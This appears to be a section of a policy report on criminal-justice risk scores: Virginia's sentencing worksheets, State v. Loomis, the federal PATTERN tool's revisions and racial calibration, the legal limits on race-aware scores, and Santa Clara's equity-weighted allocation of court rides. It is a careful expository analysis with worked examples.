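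Virginia's judges followed this tradition. They were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score, whether or not the worksheet recommended diversion. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that this leniency was an error, and argue that earlier research may have overstated how badly judges predict reoffending. If judges are unwilling to jail the young, a score that relies heavily on age cannot improve their decisions as much as simulations suggest.

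Their interpretation is plausible, but sentencing records alone can't confirm it. A judge who knows that a 20-year-old is high-risk and spares him anyway leaves the same record as one who wrongly thinks he is harmless. Other kinds of evidence could separate the two:

- Researchers could ask judges to estimate the chance of reoffending in cases that differ only in the defendant's age, before choosing a sentence. Judges who are mistaken would give the young estimates that are too low. Judges with another aim would get the risk about right and still be lenient.
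- They could tell a random half of judges how often people of each age actually reoffend. Virginia's worksheets give a score but no such rates. Mistaken judges should become stricter with the young after learning the rates.
- They could compare youth with a trait that raises risk by the same amount but has no bearing on blame. Leniency for youth alone would suggest that blame matters.

After Virginia adopted the score, incarceration of under-23s rose by about 4 points relative to older defendants. Perhaps some judges had underestimated the risk and corrected themselves, or perhaps the score led them to care more about risk, as Green fears. Judges may also spare young people because they expect prison to damage them more. That would be a judgement about later harm, h(X), and testing it would require good estimates of how prison affects people of different ages. Stevenson and Doleac's estimates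 for under-23s were too imprecise to help.

### Poverty as a risk factor

Starr (2014), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, objects to scores that count demographic traits or signs of poverty, such as unemployment. She argues that they violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because the state punishes people more severely for who they are. She also doubts that the scores predict better than judges, and expects that less discriminatory scores would do about as well.

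Judges may treat poverty as a reason for leniency, while a risk score counts it against the defendant. This weakens the common argument that judges consider a defendant's job and circumstances anyway, so a score only makes the practice open and consistent. Palo Alto University's *The Role of Risk Assessment Instruments and Algorithms in Criminal Justice Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which judges sentenced a fictional defendant who was either poor or better off. Without a risk score, the probability of incarceration was 45.8% for the poor defendant and 59.5% for the richer one. With a score, poverty made incarceration more likely. The researchers suggest that poverty reduces perceived blame but increases perceived risk, so its effect depends on which one the judge is considering. This fits the finding that judges in Virginia gave unemployed people shorter sentences than employed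 people with the same score.

Starr's own randomised experiment, which used fictional cases, also suggested that scores increase the weight given to risk relative to other sentencing aims. If so, a score can change sentences even when it gives judges no new information.

Virginia has since dropped employment and marital status from its risk scores. Its revised score for larceny uses only age, sex, prior felony convictions, prior incarceration and whether the person was on probation or under similar supervision at the time. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in incarceration, racial disparity or recidivism afterwards. This fits Starr's view that the state could do without factors like employment and marital status, but it is weak evidence because the score had little influence on judges by then.

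Starr's other main criticism, which Raji and colleagues later made too, is that a score estimates a person's risk, not how much a particular decision would change it. If 15% of a group would be reconvicted over three years, at a steady rate, locking them up for one year prevents offences leading to conviction by only about 5% of them, not counting any later effects of prison.

### State v. Loomis

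The best-known legal challenge to the use of a risk score at sentencing is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Loomis's sentencing judge had seen his score from COMPAS, the commercial tool used in Broward County. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret and he could not check how factors such as his sex affected the score.

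The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously rejected Loomis's appeal. It held that judges may consider a COMPAS score, but the score must not be the deciding factor in whether a person can be supervised safely in the community. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, a notice by COMPAS's maker, Equivant, explains that the sentence stood because the judge had cited independent factors that supported it. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reports that the court also required scores to come with written warnings about the tool's limitations. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

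The rule is hard to apply. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, in which case it made no difference. But a score is useful only if it sometimes changes a sentence, and when it does, it has in a sense decided that case. In Virginia, which Wisconsin's ruling does not bind, the recommendation determined whether about 6 in 100 defendants near the cut-off went to jail or prison, though no judge could have identified which six.

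The ruling also leaves open whether such tools belong in sentencing. *Punishing Risk* (2018) calls sentencing an "off-label" use, because the tools' creators warn that they did not design the tools to decide whether or how long to imprison someone. The American Law Institute's model sentencing code nonetheless encourages courts to use scores to find people with an unusually low risk and spare them prison.

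### Recent reforms

Pennsylvania introduced a sentencing score in 2020, also to identify candidates for alternative sentences. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), judges resisted it. Slobogin (2024), who supports risk assessment, argues that it can't deliver its full benefits unless most states drastically change their determinate sentencing, in which the court fixes a prison term at the start. The judge then has to estimate risk once, possibly years before release. This works particularly badly for young offenders, since their risk tends to fall as they grow up.

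Virginia has kept its risk scores, and the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission (2025) still reports on how closely judges follow the guidelines. But most of the state's recent changes to punishment have not depended on prediction. Since July 2022, people serving time for certain nonviolent felonies can earn up to 15 days off for every 30 they serve, based on conduct and participation in programmes (Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, 2024). Legislators also raised the value at which theft becomes a felony from $500 to $1,000, changed sentencing by juries, and limited prison for technical violations of probation.

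The average daily prison population fell about 19%, from 28,966 in fiscal year 2019 to 23,325 in fiscal year 2025. The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia think tank, credits these reforms for the drop. But the pandemic also disrupted courts and prisons in those years, and nobody has separated the two effects.

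## Federal prisons: changing a score to reduce racial disparity

Judges in Virginia could ignore the risk score, but federal law ties a person's risk category to the time they serve in prison, so changing the score can change release dates without anyone reconsidering individual cases. The First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to build a risk score for everyone in federal prison, check it each year for accuracy and racial neutrality, and reduce any disparities it finds "to the greatest extent possible". The department's revisions to its score, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), test whether changing the score itself can make a risk system serve racial justice.

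### How a category affects release

PATTERN scores men and women separately, using one scale for general recidivism and another for violent recidivism. General recidivism means any return to federal prison or new arrest within three years of release, excluding most traffic offences. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) prints the current scoring sheets. On the men's general scale, being under 26 adds 35 points and the longest criminal records add 40, while completing more than ten prison programmes subtracts 12.

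For example, a 35-year-old man might have a high school diploma, a moderate criminal record, an untreated drug problem and no history of violence, escape or misconduct in prison. He gets 21 points for age and 24 for his record, less 2 for the diploma. His total of 43 is in the medium-risk category (40 to 54). If he completes four programmes, his score falls by 9 points to 34, which is low risk.

Risk categories matter because they affect time credits, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022) explains. People earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days in approved programmes, or 15 days if they stay in the minimum or low category. Credits let them move to a halfway house or home confinement sooner, or start supervised release sooner. With few exceptions, only people in the two lower categories can use them. A low-risk prisoner can earn about six months of credit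 from a year of programmes, while a medium-risk prisoner earns about four months and usually cannot use it. If the general and violent scales put someone in different categories, the higher one counts. The law excludes people convicted of certain crimes from the credits.

A risk category affects release only if prison officials apply the credits a prisoner has earned. Congress's auditors found that the Bureau of Prisons had not applied all the credits for 71% of the 29,934 people who became eligible to move out of prison between March and December 2024. BOP Reform, a site that campaigns on federal prisons, quotes this finding in *Earned, Not Applied* (2026). In September 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a new office to oversee how credits are calculated. For many prisoners, better administration of credits might bring release forward more than any change to the score.

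### Dropping predictors

The first version of PATTERN, published in July 2019, rated 7% of Black people and 21% of white people as minimum risk, according to *A pattern of bias in PATTERN* (Long, 2022). The U.S. Department of Justice revised the tool after public criticism. It removed two predictors because they might carry racial bias, according to its report *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020). One was age at first arrest or conviction. The other was voluntary surrender, which counted in favour of people who reported to prison on their own. Someone already in jail awaiting trial can't do that, so a judge's decision to detain them could have raised their score years later.

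The department estimated that the change reduced predictive accuracy by about 1% and judged this acceptable. The AUC for general recidivism fell from 0.80 to 0.79 for men and from 0.79 to 0.78 for women. It stayed at 0.78 for both Black men and Hispanic men. These figures also reflect other changes in the same revision, which added measures of time since the last misconduct and gave credit for more programmes, mainly to reward good behaviour.

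The department called PATTERN "a neutral assessment tool" because its AUCs were similar across races. Similar AUCs don't support that conclusion, because an AUC for Black men compares Black men only with each other. It would not change if the tool added 20 points to every Black man's score. *Reprogramming Recidivism* (Cyphert 2020) also calls the AUC a weak proxy for accuracy.

Intuition about which data are biased can also be wrong. Critics wanted the department to stop counting violations of supervised release as recidivism, arguing that officials revoke the release of Black and Hispanic people more readily. The department found that these violations were the only recorded recidivism for 7.9% of white people, 7.3% of Black people and 7.5% of Hispanic people, so leaving them out would have widened the racial gap. The critics also asked the department to count convictions instead of arrests,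 but it estimated that half of the reconviction data was missing.

It is much easier to justify removing a predictor that adds almost nothing to accuracy. Jabri (2019) tested residential location as a predictor in *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, using COMPAS scores and court records from Broward County. Adding a defendant's census tract, or facts about its poverty and racial make-up, changed the share of correct recidivism predictions by between −0.03 and 0.04 percentage points. Yet these variables accounted for 19% to 24% of the gap in COMPAS scores between Black and white defendants, and for 9% to 19% of the gap between defendants who used a public defender and those who did not.

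The first result is good evidence that a new tool could leave out location with no real loss of accuracy. The second is less certain. The COMPAS formula is secret, so Jabri inferred the role of location from where defendants lived, and some of the apparent effect of location could come from answers about friends, family or work that differ between neighbourhoods. If so, removing location from the formula might narrow the gap by less than a fifth. PATTERN does not use location, so federal prisons cannot narrow the gap this way.

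### Coding errors and new weights

Outside consultants who reviewed PATTERN found mistakes in the data behind its weights. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*, correcting the mistakes changed the weights for 37 of 60 possible answers and would have put about 11% of men and 10% of women in a different risk category. Staff were also scoring prisoners by hand, and more than a fifth of prisoners had a category that did not match the computed one. The bureau automated the scoring in 2021 and adopted the new weights, as version 1.3, in 2022.

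| Version | Main changes | Main reasons | AUC, men's general scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Original 17 factors | | 0.80 |
| January 2020 (1.2) | Two predictors removed; measures of recent conduct and more programmes added | Racial bias; incentives | 0.79 |
| 2022 (1.3) | New weights; new cut-points for the general scales | Coding errors; racial disparity and wider access to credits | 0.775 |

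The last figure comes from people released in fiscal year 2019, while the earlier figures come from previous groups and faulty data. The fall from 0.79 to 0.775 therefore does not measure how much the changes made for racial equity reduced accuracy.

### Moving the cut-points

In April 2022 the attorney general changed the cut-points, the scores at which one category ends and the next begins. The low category on the men's general scale now ends at 39. The Justice Department said its goals were more access to time credits, smaller racial disparities, and continued public safety. It did not change the cut-points for violence. It projected the effects for men using data on people released in 2016 and 2017.

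| Group | Minimum or low risk, old cut-points | Minimum or low risk, new cut-points |
|---|---|---|
| White | 55.7% | 65.2% |
| Black | 31.7% | 43.1% |
| Hispanic | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| Native American | 21.7% | 33.8% |
| Asian | 70.0% | 78.9% |

For women the change was smaller, from 79.0% to 83.7% for white women and from 73.9% to 79.4% for Black women, because most women were already in the lower categories.

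The department presented this as a reduction in disparity and reported that the ratio of the white share to the Black share among men fell from 1.76 to 1.42, but its own percentages give 1.51 for the second figure. The difference between the two shares fell only slightly, from 24.0 to 22.1 percentage points. Relative disparity grew in the medium and high categories, where men usually can't use their credits. Black men had been 1.54 times as likely as white men to be in those categories and became 1.64 times as likely. The clearest gain was that 11 more of every 100 Black men could qualify for earlier release.

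Moving the cut-points left the AUC unchanged but raised the level of risk the department was willing to accept. Men in the new low category had a 33% chance of recidivism, which the department considered consistent with public safety. In effect, the department relaxed one threshold for everybody, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest for bail.

The chance to lower one's score may matter more for the racial gap than the new cut-points. The National Institute of Justice applied version 1.3 to men released in 2019. At their first assessment, 54.5% of white men and 26.6% of Black men fell in the lower general categories. By their last, the figures were 62.0% and 40.9%, so the gap had narrowed from 28 points to 21. Ageing accounts for about a third of the average fall in men's general scores. The rest comes from things like programmes and good conduct, which the department gave more weight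 for reasons unrelated to race.

### The same score, different risks

The yearly reviews also test PATTERN's calibration by race, and it fails. A scale overpredicts for a group if people in that group reoffend less often than white people with the same score, and underpredicts if they reoffend more often. The table, calculated from the National Institute of Justice's counts, shows the share of men released in 2019 who had any recidivism within three years.

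| General category | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 12% | 7% | 7% | 12% |
| Low | 32% | 30% | 31% | 56% |
| Medium | 63% | 55% | 58% | 78% |
| High | 80% | 76% | 76% | 87% |

Black men had lower recidivism rates than white men in every risk category. At the same score, their chance of recidivism was 6.6 percentage points lower on average. The reviews found no significant difference for Black men released in 2014 and 2015, but a difference of 2 points for those released in 2016 and 3 points for those released in 2017. Among men who did not reoffend, 41% of Black men and 19% of white men had been placed in the higher risk categories.

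Combining categories hides the overprediction. In the minimum and low categories together, 28% of Black men and 26% of white men reoffended, because a much larger share of the white men were in the minimum category. An official who compared reoffending rates only among people eligible to use credits might conclude that the tool slightly underpredicted reoffending by Black men.

The violence scale errs in the other direction, since Black men were 4.9 points more likely than white men with the same score to have a new arrest for violence. Native American men had a recidivism rate 12.5 points higher than their scores on the general scale predicted. Some of that gap may reflect supervision violations rather than new crimes, because returns to prison count as recidivism. In the department's earlier figures, 13.8% of Native American and Asian people combined had violations of supervised release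 as their only recidivism, nearly twice the rate for white people.

The department acknowledged that the 2022 cut-points would not directly correct these errors. Since 2023, the Bureau of Prisons has been working with the University of California, Berkeley, to obtain reconviction data, which might reduce the errors that come from relying on arrests. All these results also come from people released before the bureau began using PATTERN in January 2020, so they don't measure how the tool has performed since prisoners gained a reason to lower their scores.

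### Letting the model use race

The direct remedy for overprediction is to give the model each person's race. *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?* (Purves and Davis, 2023) distinguishes two ways to do this. Each race can have its own cut-point or its own "track", a version of the model with the predictors and weights that work best for that group. For example, the Black track might give less weight to past drug arrests, to account for heavier policing.

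The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that tracks, unlike cut-points, do not treat people differently because of race in the sense that matters legally. She compares them with the census, where recording race affects individuals only remotely, and with a suspect's description, which mentions race without generalising about a racial group. Purves and Davis disagree, and imagine two burglars who are alike except for race, each with two drug convictions and six points for other factors. The white track adds two points per conviction and the Black track adds one. The white burglar therefore scores ten, which meets the high-risk cut-off, while the Black burglar scores eight. The difference is due to race alone, and it rests on a generalisation about what drug convictions mean for each group.

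They draw a different moral distinction between separate cut-points and tracks. A more lenient cut-point for Black defendants puts every white defendant at a disadvantage from the start, whereas tracks could in principle benefit all groups by making predictions more accurate, even if some members of each group do worse. They leave open whether this difference is enough to make separate cut-points wrong.

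With PATTERN, tracks might not benefit every group. At a general score where half of white men reoffend, the published estimates imply a rate of about 42% for Black men, 44% for Hispanic men and 66% for Native American men. A model that used race would move some Black and Hispanic men into the lower risk categories and some Native American men out of them. But it would raise Black men's scores on the violence scale. Since each man is assigned the higher of his categories on the two scales, more accurate scores might free fewer Black men than the general scale alone suggests. Purves and Davis consider only Black and white defendants, which makes it easier to imagine that everyone would benefit.

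### Lowering scores for Black defendants

In *Affirmative Algorithms* (2022), Zhang argues on grounds beyond accuracy that pretrial scores should be lower for Black defendants. The argument relies on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's theory of relational equality, under which a society is equal when its members have the basic capabilities they need to relate to one another as moral equals and take full part in democracy. In an unjust society, detention can reduce Black communities' access to these capabilities more than white communities', so equally accurate decisions can have unequal consequences. Zhang does not argue that courts should use risk scores, only that this would be the fairest version if they do.

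The claim about consequences resembles the argument for counting later harm, h(X), in the threshold, but harm also varies within each race. A fixed reduction for Black defendants would give each the same benefit whether or not his family depends on him, and would give nothing to a white defendant whose family depends on him.

Subtracting a fixed number of points from a group's scores has the same effect as giving that group a separate cut-point. If the low category ends at 39, taking six points off every Black man's general score is the same as ending the category at 45 for Black men. The National Institute of Justice estimates that each additional point goes with about 6% higher odds of recidivism, so a six-point reduction would roughly cancel the overprediction on that scale. A reduction of up to about that size serves both relational equality and accuracy. A larger one would understate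 Black men's measured risk relative to white men's, and its supporters would have to justify it by the harm of imprisonment or by bias in the arrest data.

### What an altered score hides

The main objection to lowering a score for equity is that the decision maker can no longer read the risk from it. Suppose a defendant has a 30% risk and the adjusted score shows 20%. A judge who believes the score may not order supervision that would have prevented a crime. A judge who knows about the adjustment may add the ten points back. And a judge who already gives Black defendants the benefit of the doubt because of past discrimination will account for that discrimination twice.

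These errors spread when agencies use a score for new purposes. During the pandemic, Attorney General William Barr made a certain PATTERN score one of the conditions for home confinement, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. An adjustment based on the harm of a longer prison term would also have affected this decision about the risk of infection, for which the right adjustment could be quite different.

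Supporters of altered scores can reply that the score may be the only place to account for equity, because many officials never weigh the risk at all. Kentucky's judges heard a risk level without the number behind it, and federal law depends on whether a prisoner is in one of two categories. A prison case manager who calculates credits has nowhere to record that another year in prison would leave a child without a parent.

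This defence is reasonable for a designer who controls only the score, but weaker for PATTERN, because the attorney general also controls the cut-points. The 2022 revision let more Black men qualify for release without changing what the points meant, which is close to what Kleinberg and colleagues recommend. However, the category names became less informative, because few people would guess that "low risk" means a one-in-three chance of recidivism. Printing the recidivism rate next to each category would make this clear.

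Dropping a predictor hides less about people's risk than lowering scores by race, because designers can refit the remaining weights so that the score still matches average outcomes. But it removes information about individuals, and designers can't choose whom the resulting errors affect.

### What US law allows

Under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, courts apply strict scrutiny to any government system that classifies people by race. The government must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In *Johnson v. California* (2005), the Supreme Court held that this standard applies in prisons too. Jabri quotes Starr, who wrote in 2014 that there was a "general consensus" that using race in sentencing scores would be unconstitutional.

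The law has since become stricter. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The majority wrote that its precedents outside higher education had accepted only two compelling interests: remedying specific, identified instances of illegal discrimination, and preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot. It rejected remedying discrimination in society at large as a justification, and held that race may not count against anyone or be used as a stereotype.

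Lower scores for Black defendants would probably fail this test, because Zhang justifies them by the injustice of society as a whole. The argument for racial tracks is stronger, since their purpose is accuracy, and Purves and Davis think the moral differences they identify might help tracks survive strict scrutiny. But their article appeared before the 2023 ruling, and a track relies on the kind of group generalisation that the majority distrusted. Tracks that raised Native American prisoners' scores would also be harder to defend because of *Buck v. Davis* (2017). In that Texas death penalty case, an expert had linked being Black with future violence, and the Court wrote that "our law punishes people for what they do, not who they are".

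Removing predictors or moving a common cut-point is much safer legally, because neither requires anyone to look at a prisoner's race. But a rule that never mentions race can still trigger strict scrutiny if officials adopted it for a racial purpose, and in 2022 the department listed reducing racial disparities among its goals. The nearest precedent concerns a selective public high school in Virginia. Its new admissions policy ignored applicants' race, but opponents said the policy aimed to change the school's racial mix. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

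Disparate-impact law restricts neutral policies that fall more heavily on one racial group without sufficient justification. The Constitution alone does not forbid such policies, but Justice Department rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act long applied this restriction to recipients of federal money, including many state courts and county jails. Executive Order 14281, of April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and in December 2025 the department repealed its Title VI disparate-impact rules. Going into 2026, a county using a risk score with a large racial gap therefore faced less federal pressure to change it, though intentional discrimination remained illegal.

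Title VI has never applied to the Bureau of Prisons, which is a federal agency, and an executive order can't repeal the First Step Act. The Justice Department therefore still has a statutory duty to reduce PATTERN's racial disparities as far as possible, even though the administration opposes judging policies by their racial effects. The Supreme Court has not decided whether that duty could justify a score that uses race, or whether correcting a measured overprediction counts as discrimination or as a remedy for it.

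## Santa Clara County, California: writing equity into the objective

A designer can write judgements about equity into the objective, the quantity that the decision rule maximises, and leave the risk score's predictions unchanged. The Justice Department instead revised the PATTERN risk score itself to reduce racial disparity. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) sets out the most explicit method for writing equity into the objective.

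Their example concerns whom to help rather than whom to detain. The public defender's office in Santa Clara County, which includes San Jose, represents tens of thousands of people a year who cannot afford a lawyer. When a client misses court, the judge often issues a bench warrant, which allows the police to arrest the client the next time they encounter them. Some clients miss court because they have no easy way to get there. The office could pay for some clients' rides, but not everyone's, so it has to decide who gets one.

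### Counting only attendance

The researchers had data on 22,283 of the office's cases from 2017 to 2019. They fitted a model to the 2017 and 2018 cases and used it to estimate each 2019 client's chance of attending court without help. The model used age, race, the seriousness of the charge, past attendance, the date of the hearing and the distance to the courthouse. They assumed that a ride costs $5 a mile and guarantees attendance.

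An office that wants the most appearances for its money should rank clients by how much a ride increases their chance of appearing per dollar spent. A client who lives two miles away and has a 20% chance of missing court needs a $10 ride, which adds 0.02 appearances per dollar. A client who lives eight miles away and has a 40% chance of missing court needs a $40 ride, which adds only 0.01. The first client gets priority despite being more likely to attend without a ride.

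Santa Clara's Vietnamese residents tend to live farther from the courthouse than its white residents. If the county used the ranking to allocate a budget of about $80,000, it would spend $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client. Nobody would have intended this gap, and a more accurate model of attendance would not necessarily narrow it.

### The terms of the objective

Let π be the policy for allocating help, S its average spending per client, and S(g) its average spending per client in group g. The office chooses the policy that maximises

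U(π) = E[r] − Σ λ(g) |S(g) − S|, subject to S ≤ b

where r is the value of what happens to each client, λ(g) is the weight on equity for group g, and b is the budget per client.

In the simplest version, r is 1 if the client attends court and 0 otherwise. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also describe a richer version, which can be written as

r = (A + kY)(1 + mF)

where A is 1 if the client gets a ride, Y is 1 if the client attends, and F is 1 if the client often encounters the police. The ride counts as a benefit in itself, and attendance is worth k rides. Both count for more when F is 1, because an open warrant is more likely to put that client in jail. With k = 4 and m = 0.5, a client who gets a ride and attends contributes 5 to the total, or 7.5 if they often meet the police. This would favour people from heavily policed neighbourhoods without mentioning race.

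The second term subtracts a penalty when spending on a group differs from the overall average. The weight λ(g) is the amount of value the office would give up to bring the group's spending one dollar closer to that average. The designer also has to choose whether to equalise spending or the number of rides, and the method can handle either. Vietnamese clients tend to live farther away than white clients, so equal spending would buy them fewer rides, and an office that wanted equal numbers of rides would have to spend more on them.

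### A small case with 100 rides

Suppose the office has 100 equally priced rides for two groups of 100 clients each. A ride adds an average of 0.30 appearances in group A and 0.20 in group B. Giving every ride to group A adds 30 appearances, while giving each group 50 rides adds 15 + 10 = 25.

Suppose the objective is now the additional appearances minus λ for each ride by which the groups differ. The first policy scores 30 − 100λ and the second scores 25, so equal division scores higher once λ exceeds 0.05. An intermediate split never scores higher than both, because each ride moved from A to B reduces appearances by 0.10 and narrows the difference by two rides. If moving one ride improves the score, the office should keep moving rides until both groups receive the same number.

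Compromise becomes worthwhile when the effect varies among clients within a group. Suppose the effects are spread evenly from 0 to 0.60 in group A and from 0 to 0.40 in group B. The averages are the same as before, but the office can now identify the clients in each group who would benefit most.

| Rides to A and B | Additional appearances | Objective at λ = 0.025 | Objective at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
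| 60 and 40 | 38.00 | 37.50 | 36.00 |
| 55 and 45 | 37.88 | 37.63 | 36.88 |
| 50 and 50 | 37.50 | 37.50 | 37.50 |

With no weight on equity, the 60–40 split is best. At λ = 0.025 the best split is 55–45, and at λ = 0.05 or more it is 50–50. Equal division now yields half an appearance fewer than the maximum, where before it yielded five fewer. Knowing whom a ride would help raises the total under equal division from 25 to 37.5 appearances, a gain far larger than the loss from dividing equally. Better prediction is therefore valuable here, provided it predicts the effect of a ride.

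### Solving for the best policy

The office has thousands of clients and several kinds of help to offer, so it cannot compare every policy by hand. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues turn the problem into a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Solving it gives the probability of offering each kind of help to each type of client. Expected attendance and expected cost are both weighted sums of these probabilities, with fixed weights, as a linear program requires.

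The absolute value in the equity term does not fit that form, so the researchers replace it with a new variable w(g) for each group and require S(g) − S to lie between −w(g) and w(g). Because the objective subtracts λ(g)w(g), maximizing it makes w(g) as small as the limits allow, which is the size of the gap between S(g) and S. With 1,000 types of client, 10 groups and five kinds of help, ordinary software finds the best policy in a second or two.

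If the only choice is between a ride and no ride, and each client belongs to one group, the solution is to set a threshold for each group and offer a ride to each member for whom its effect per dollar exceeds that threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues derived similar race-specific thresholds for detention, but theirs apply to a person's risk instead of the effect of a decision.

With more than two options, ranking by effect per dollar can fail. In one of the paper's examples, every client has a 10% chance of attending without help. For a tenth of clients, $10 of help raises the chance to 60% and $1 of help raises it to 30%. For everyone else, $10 raises it to 20% and $1 raises it to 12%. The $1 option has the larger effect per dollar for both types. But with a budget of $1 per person, giving everyone the $1 option results in 13.8% attendance, while spending all the money on the $10 option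 for the most responsive tenth results in 15%.

The method cannot handle every objective. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard if a policymaker may specify any objective, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. An objective that gave credit only for certain exact combinations of recipients could pose this problem. Penalties based on absolute gaps avoid it, and penalties based on squared gaps are harder to handle but still feasible.

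### Learning what help does

The linear program requires estimates of how each kind of help affects each type of client, which an office starting a new programme doesn't have. The office could run a randomised trial first to get them. The researchers calculated how many people would be enough for a trial to find a nearly optimal policy. The number is the same with or without the equity term, because the office can calculate the spending gap exactly from the policy and needs the trial only to estimate the effects of help.

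An ordinary trial keeps giving rides at random even after it becomes clear that some people don't benefit. *Learning to Be Fair* therefore also tests adaptive methods, which update the estimates after each client and solve the linear program again. Upper confidence bound (UCB) uses an estimate near the top of the plausible range for each option, so it tries uncertain options until more data lower their estimates. Thompson sampling draws plausible effects at random and treats them as the true effects.

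The researchers tested these methods in a simulation based on the records of 12,646 white and Vietnamese clients. Each client could get a ride, a $7.50 transit voucher or nothing, and the budget was $5 per person. In 2,000 simulated experiments with 1,000 clients each, both adaptive methods did better than a randomised trial while they were learning, and they also learned better policies.

The equity weight also narrowed spending gaps as intended, but only partly. UCB spent $3.36 less per Vietnamese client than the $5 average with a weight of zero, and $2.21 less with a weight of 0.004. At the higher weight, a one-dollar gap for one group counts as much as a 0.4-percentage-point drop in overall attendance.

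These figures illustrate the method and are not forecasts for Santa Clara. Attendance in the real records was around 90%, but the researchers lowered it to about 51% in the simulation so that help could have a larger effect. They also raised attendance among Vietnamese clients to about 71%, which sharpened the conflict between attendance and equal spending. The effects of rides and vouchers were assumptions too.

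### Who should set the weight?

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues surveyed 136 people, matched to the US population by age, sex and ethnicity, about how they would make the trade-off. Respondents imagined a place with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where Black residents tend to live farther from the courthouse and rides for them cost more. They chose how to divide the rides, and the vast majority gave up some efficiency so that Black clients would get more of them. On average, both Democrats and Republicans gave Black clients about half the rides, but answers varied widely within each party, and Democrats were more likely than Republicans to give Black clients more than half.

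The survey is good evidence that many people value both aims, but it doesn't establish what the weight should be. The average answer was one half, but people disagreed a lot, and the sample was small. The survey also asked about shares of rides, whereas the objective for Santa Clara uses dollars. The researchers suggest improving the survey by asking people to choose between pairs of realistic outcomes and inferring their weights from the answers, but someone would still have to decide whose answers count.

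The public defender's office is an awkward choice to set the weight, because its lawyers owe loyalty to each client and the weight determines which clients go without rides. Researchers have no authority to set it. An elected county board has a better claim, since it controls the budget and voters can remove its members, though it should consult clients, who know how missing a hearing affects them. If the board declined to choose a weight, it would in effect set it at zero. The board could publish its choice in plain terms. In the example with 100 rides, a weight of 0.05 means accepting one fewer appearance to move ten rides from group A to group B.

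### Risk and the effect of help

An office with a risk score might simply offer rides to the clients most likely to miss court. But the people at highest risk are not always the people whom a ride would help most. The two rules are:

- by risk, help a client if P(miss without help) > t
- by effect, help a client if P(miss without help) − P(miss with help) > t

Suppose one client has a 70% chance of missing court because of a severe drug problem, and a ride would lower it to 65%. Another has a 40% chance because no bus runs to the courthouse, and a ride would lower it to 10%. A rule that gives rides to the clients at highest risk would choose the first client, even if the risk scores were accurate, but a ride for the second would prevent six times as many missed dates on average.

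Chelsea Barabas and colleagues argued more broadly in *Interventions over Predictions* (2018) that the main ethical question about risk scores is what they are for. They said researchers should use statistics to understand what causes crime and how to reduce it, rather than to predict who will offend.

There are also reasons to target by risk. Raji and colleagues point out that this approach can express a commitment to the people who are worst off, and that risk is easier to estimate than the effect of help. Many American homelessness services give priority to people with high vulnerability scores, although more people might find stable housing if they chose those who would benefit most. If the neediest people gain little from the current help, they may need more intensive help.

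The first Santa Clara calculation assumes that a ride always works, so it cannot show how much this distinction matters. Under that assumption, the effect of a ride equals the client's chance of missing court without one, and the two rankings differ only because of the cost of the ride. Evidence from real programmes suggests that the assumption is far too optimistic.

### What rides and reminders have achieved

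*Can transportation subsidies reduce failures to appear in criminal court?* (Brough, Freedman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first randomised trial of transport subsidies for defendants. People leaving jail in Seattle after a first hearing on minor charges got a free transit card if they left on randomly chosen days. Early cards carried $15, which half of the recipients used up within 22 days, often before their next hearing. Later cards gave two to three months of free travel.

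In a randomised trial with Santa Clara's public defender, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2025) assigned 5,709 clients to receive either no automated reminders or text message reminders seven days, three days and one day before each hearing (*Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*).

| Programme | Outcome | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle transit cards | Missed first pretrial hearing | 42% | 47% |
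| Santa Clara reminders | Warrant at first court date | 12.1% | 9.7% |
| Santa Clara reminders | Warrant at any date in the study | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| Santa Clara reminders | Jailed on a warrant for missing court | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The Seattle trial found no evidence that transit cards improved attendance. The pandemic cut it short at 468 of a planned 4,000 people, so a moderate benefit remains possible. The 95% confidence intervals include a fall in missed hearings of up to 6 percentage points for both kinds of card combined, and up to 15 points for the longer pass. Even with reductions that large, preventing one missed hearing would cost at least $900 overall or $500 with the longer pass, compared with an estimated $454 in court staff time for each missed date. Recipients of the longer pass used it heavily, averaging 77 trips in 60 days, so it may have helped them in other ways.

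The simulation in *Learning to Be Fair* assumed much larger effects. Under its formulas, a client who lives five miles from court and would otherwise have a 50% chance of attending has a 74% chance with a transit voucher and 98% with a ride. The voucher's assumed effect of 24 percentage points is well above even the most favourable reading of the Seattle results.

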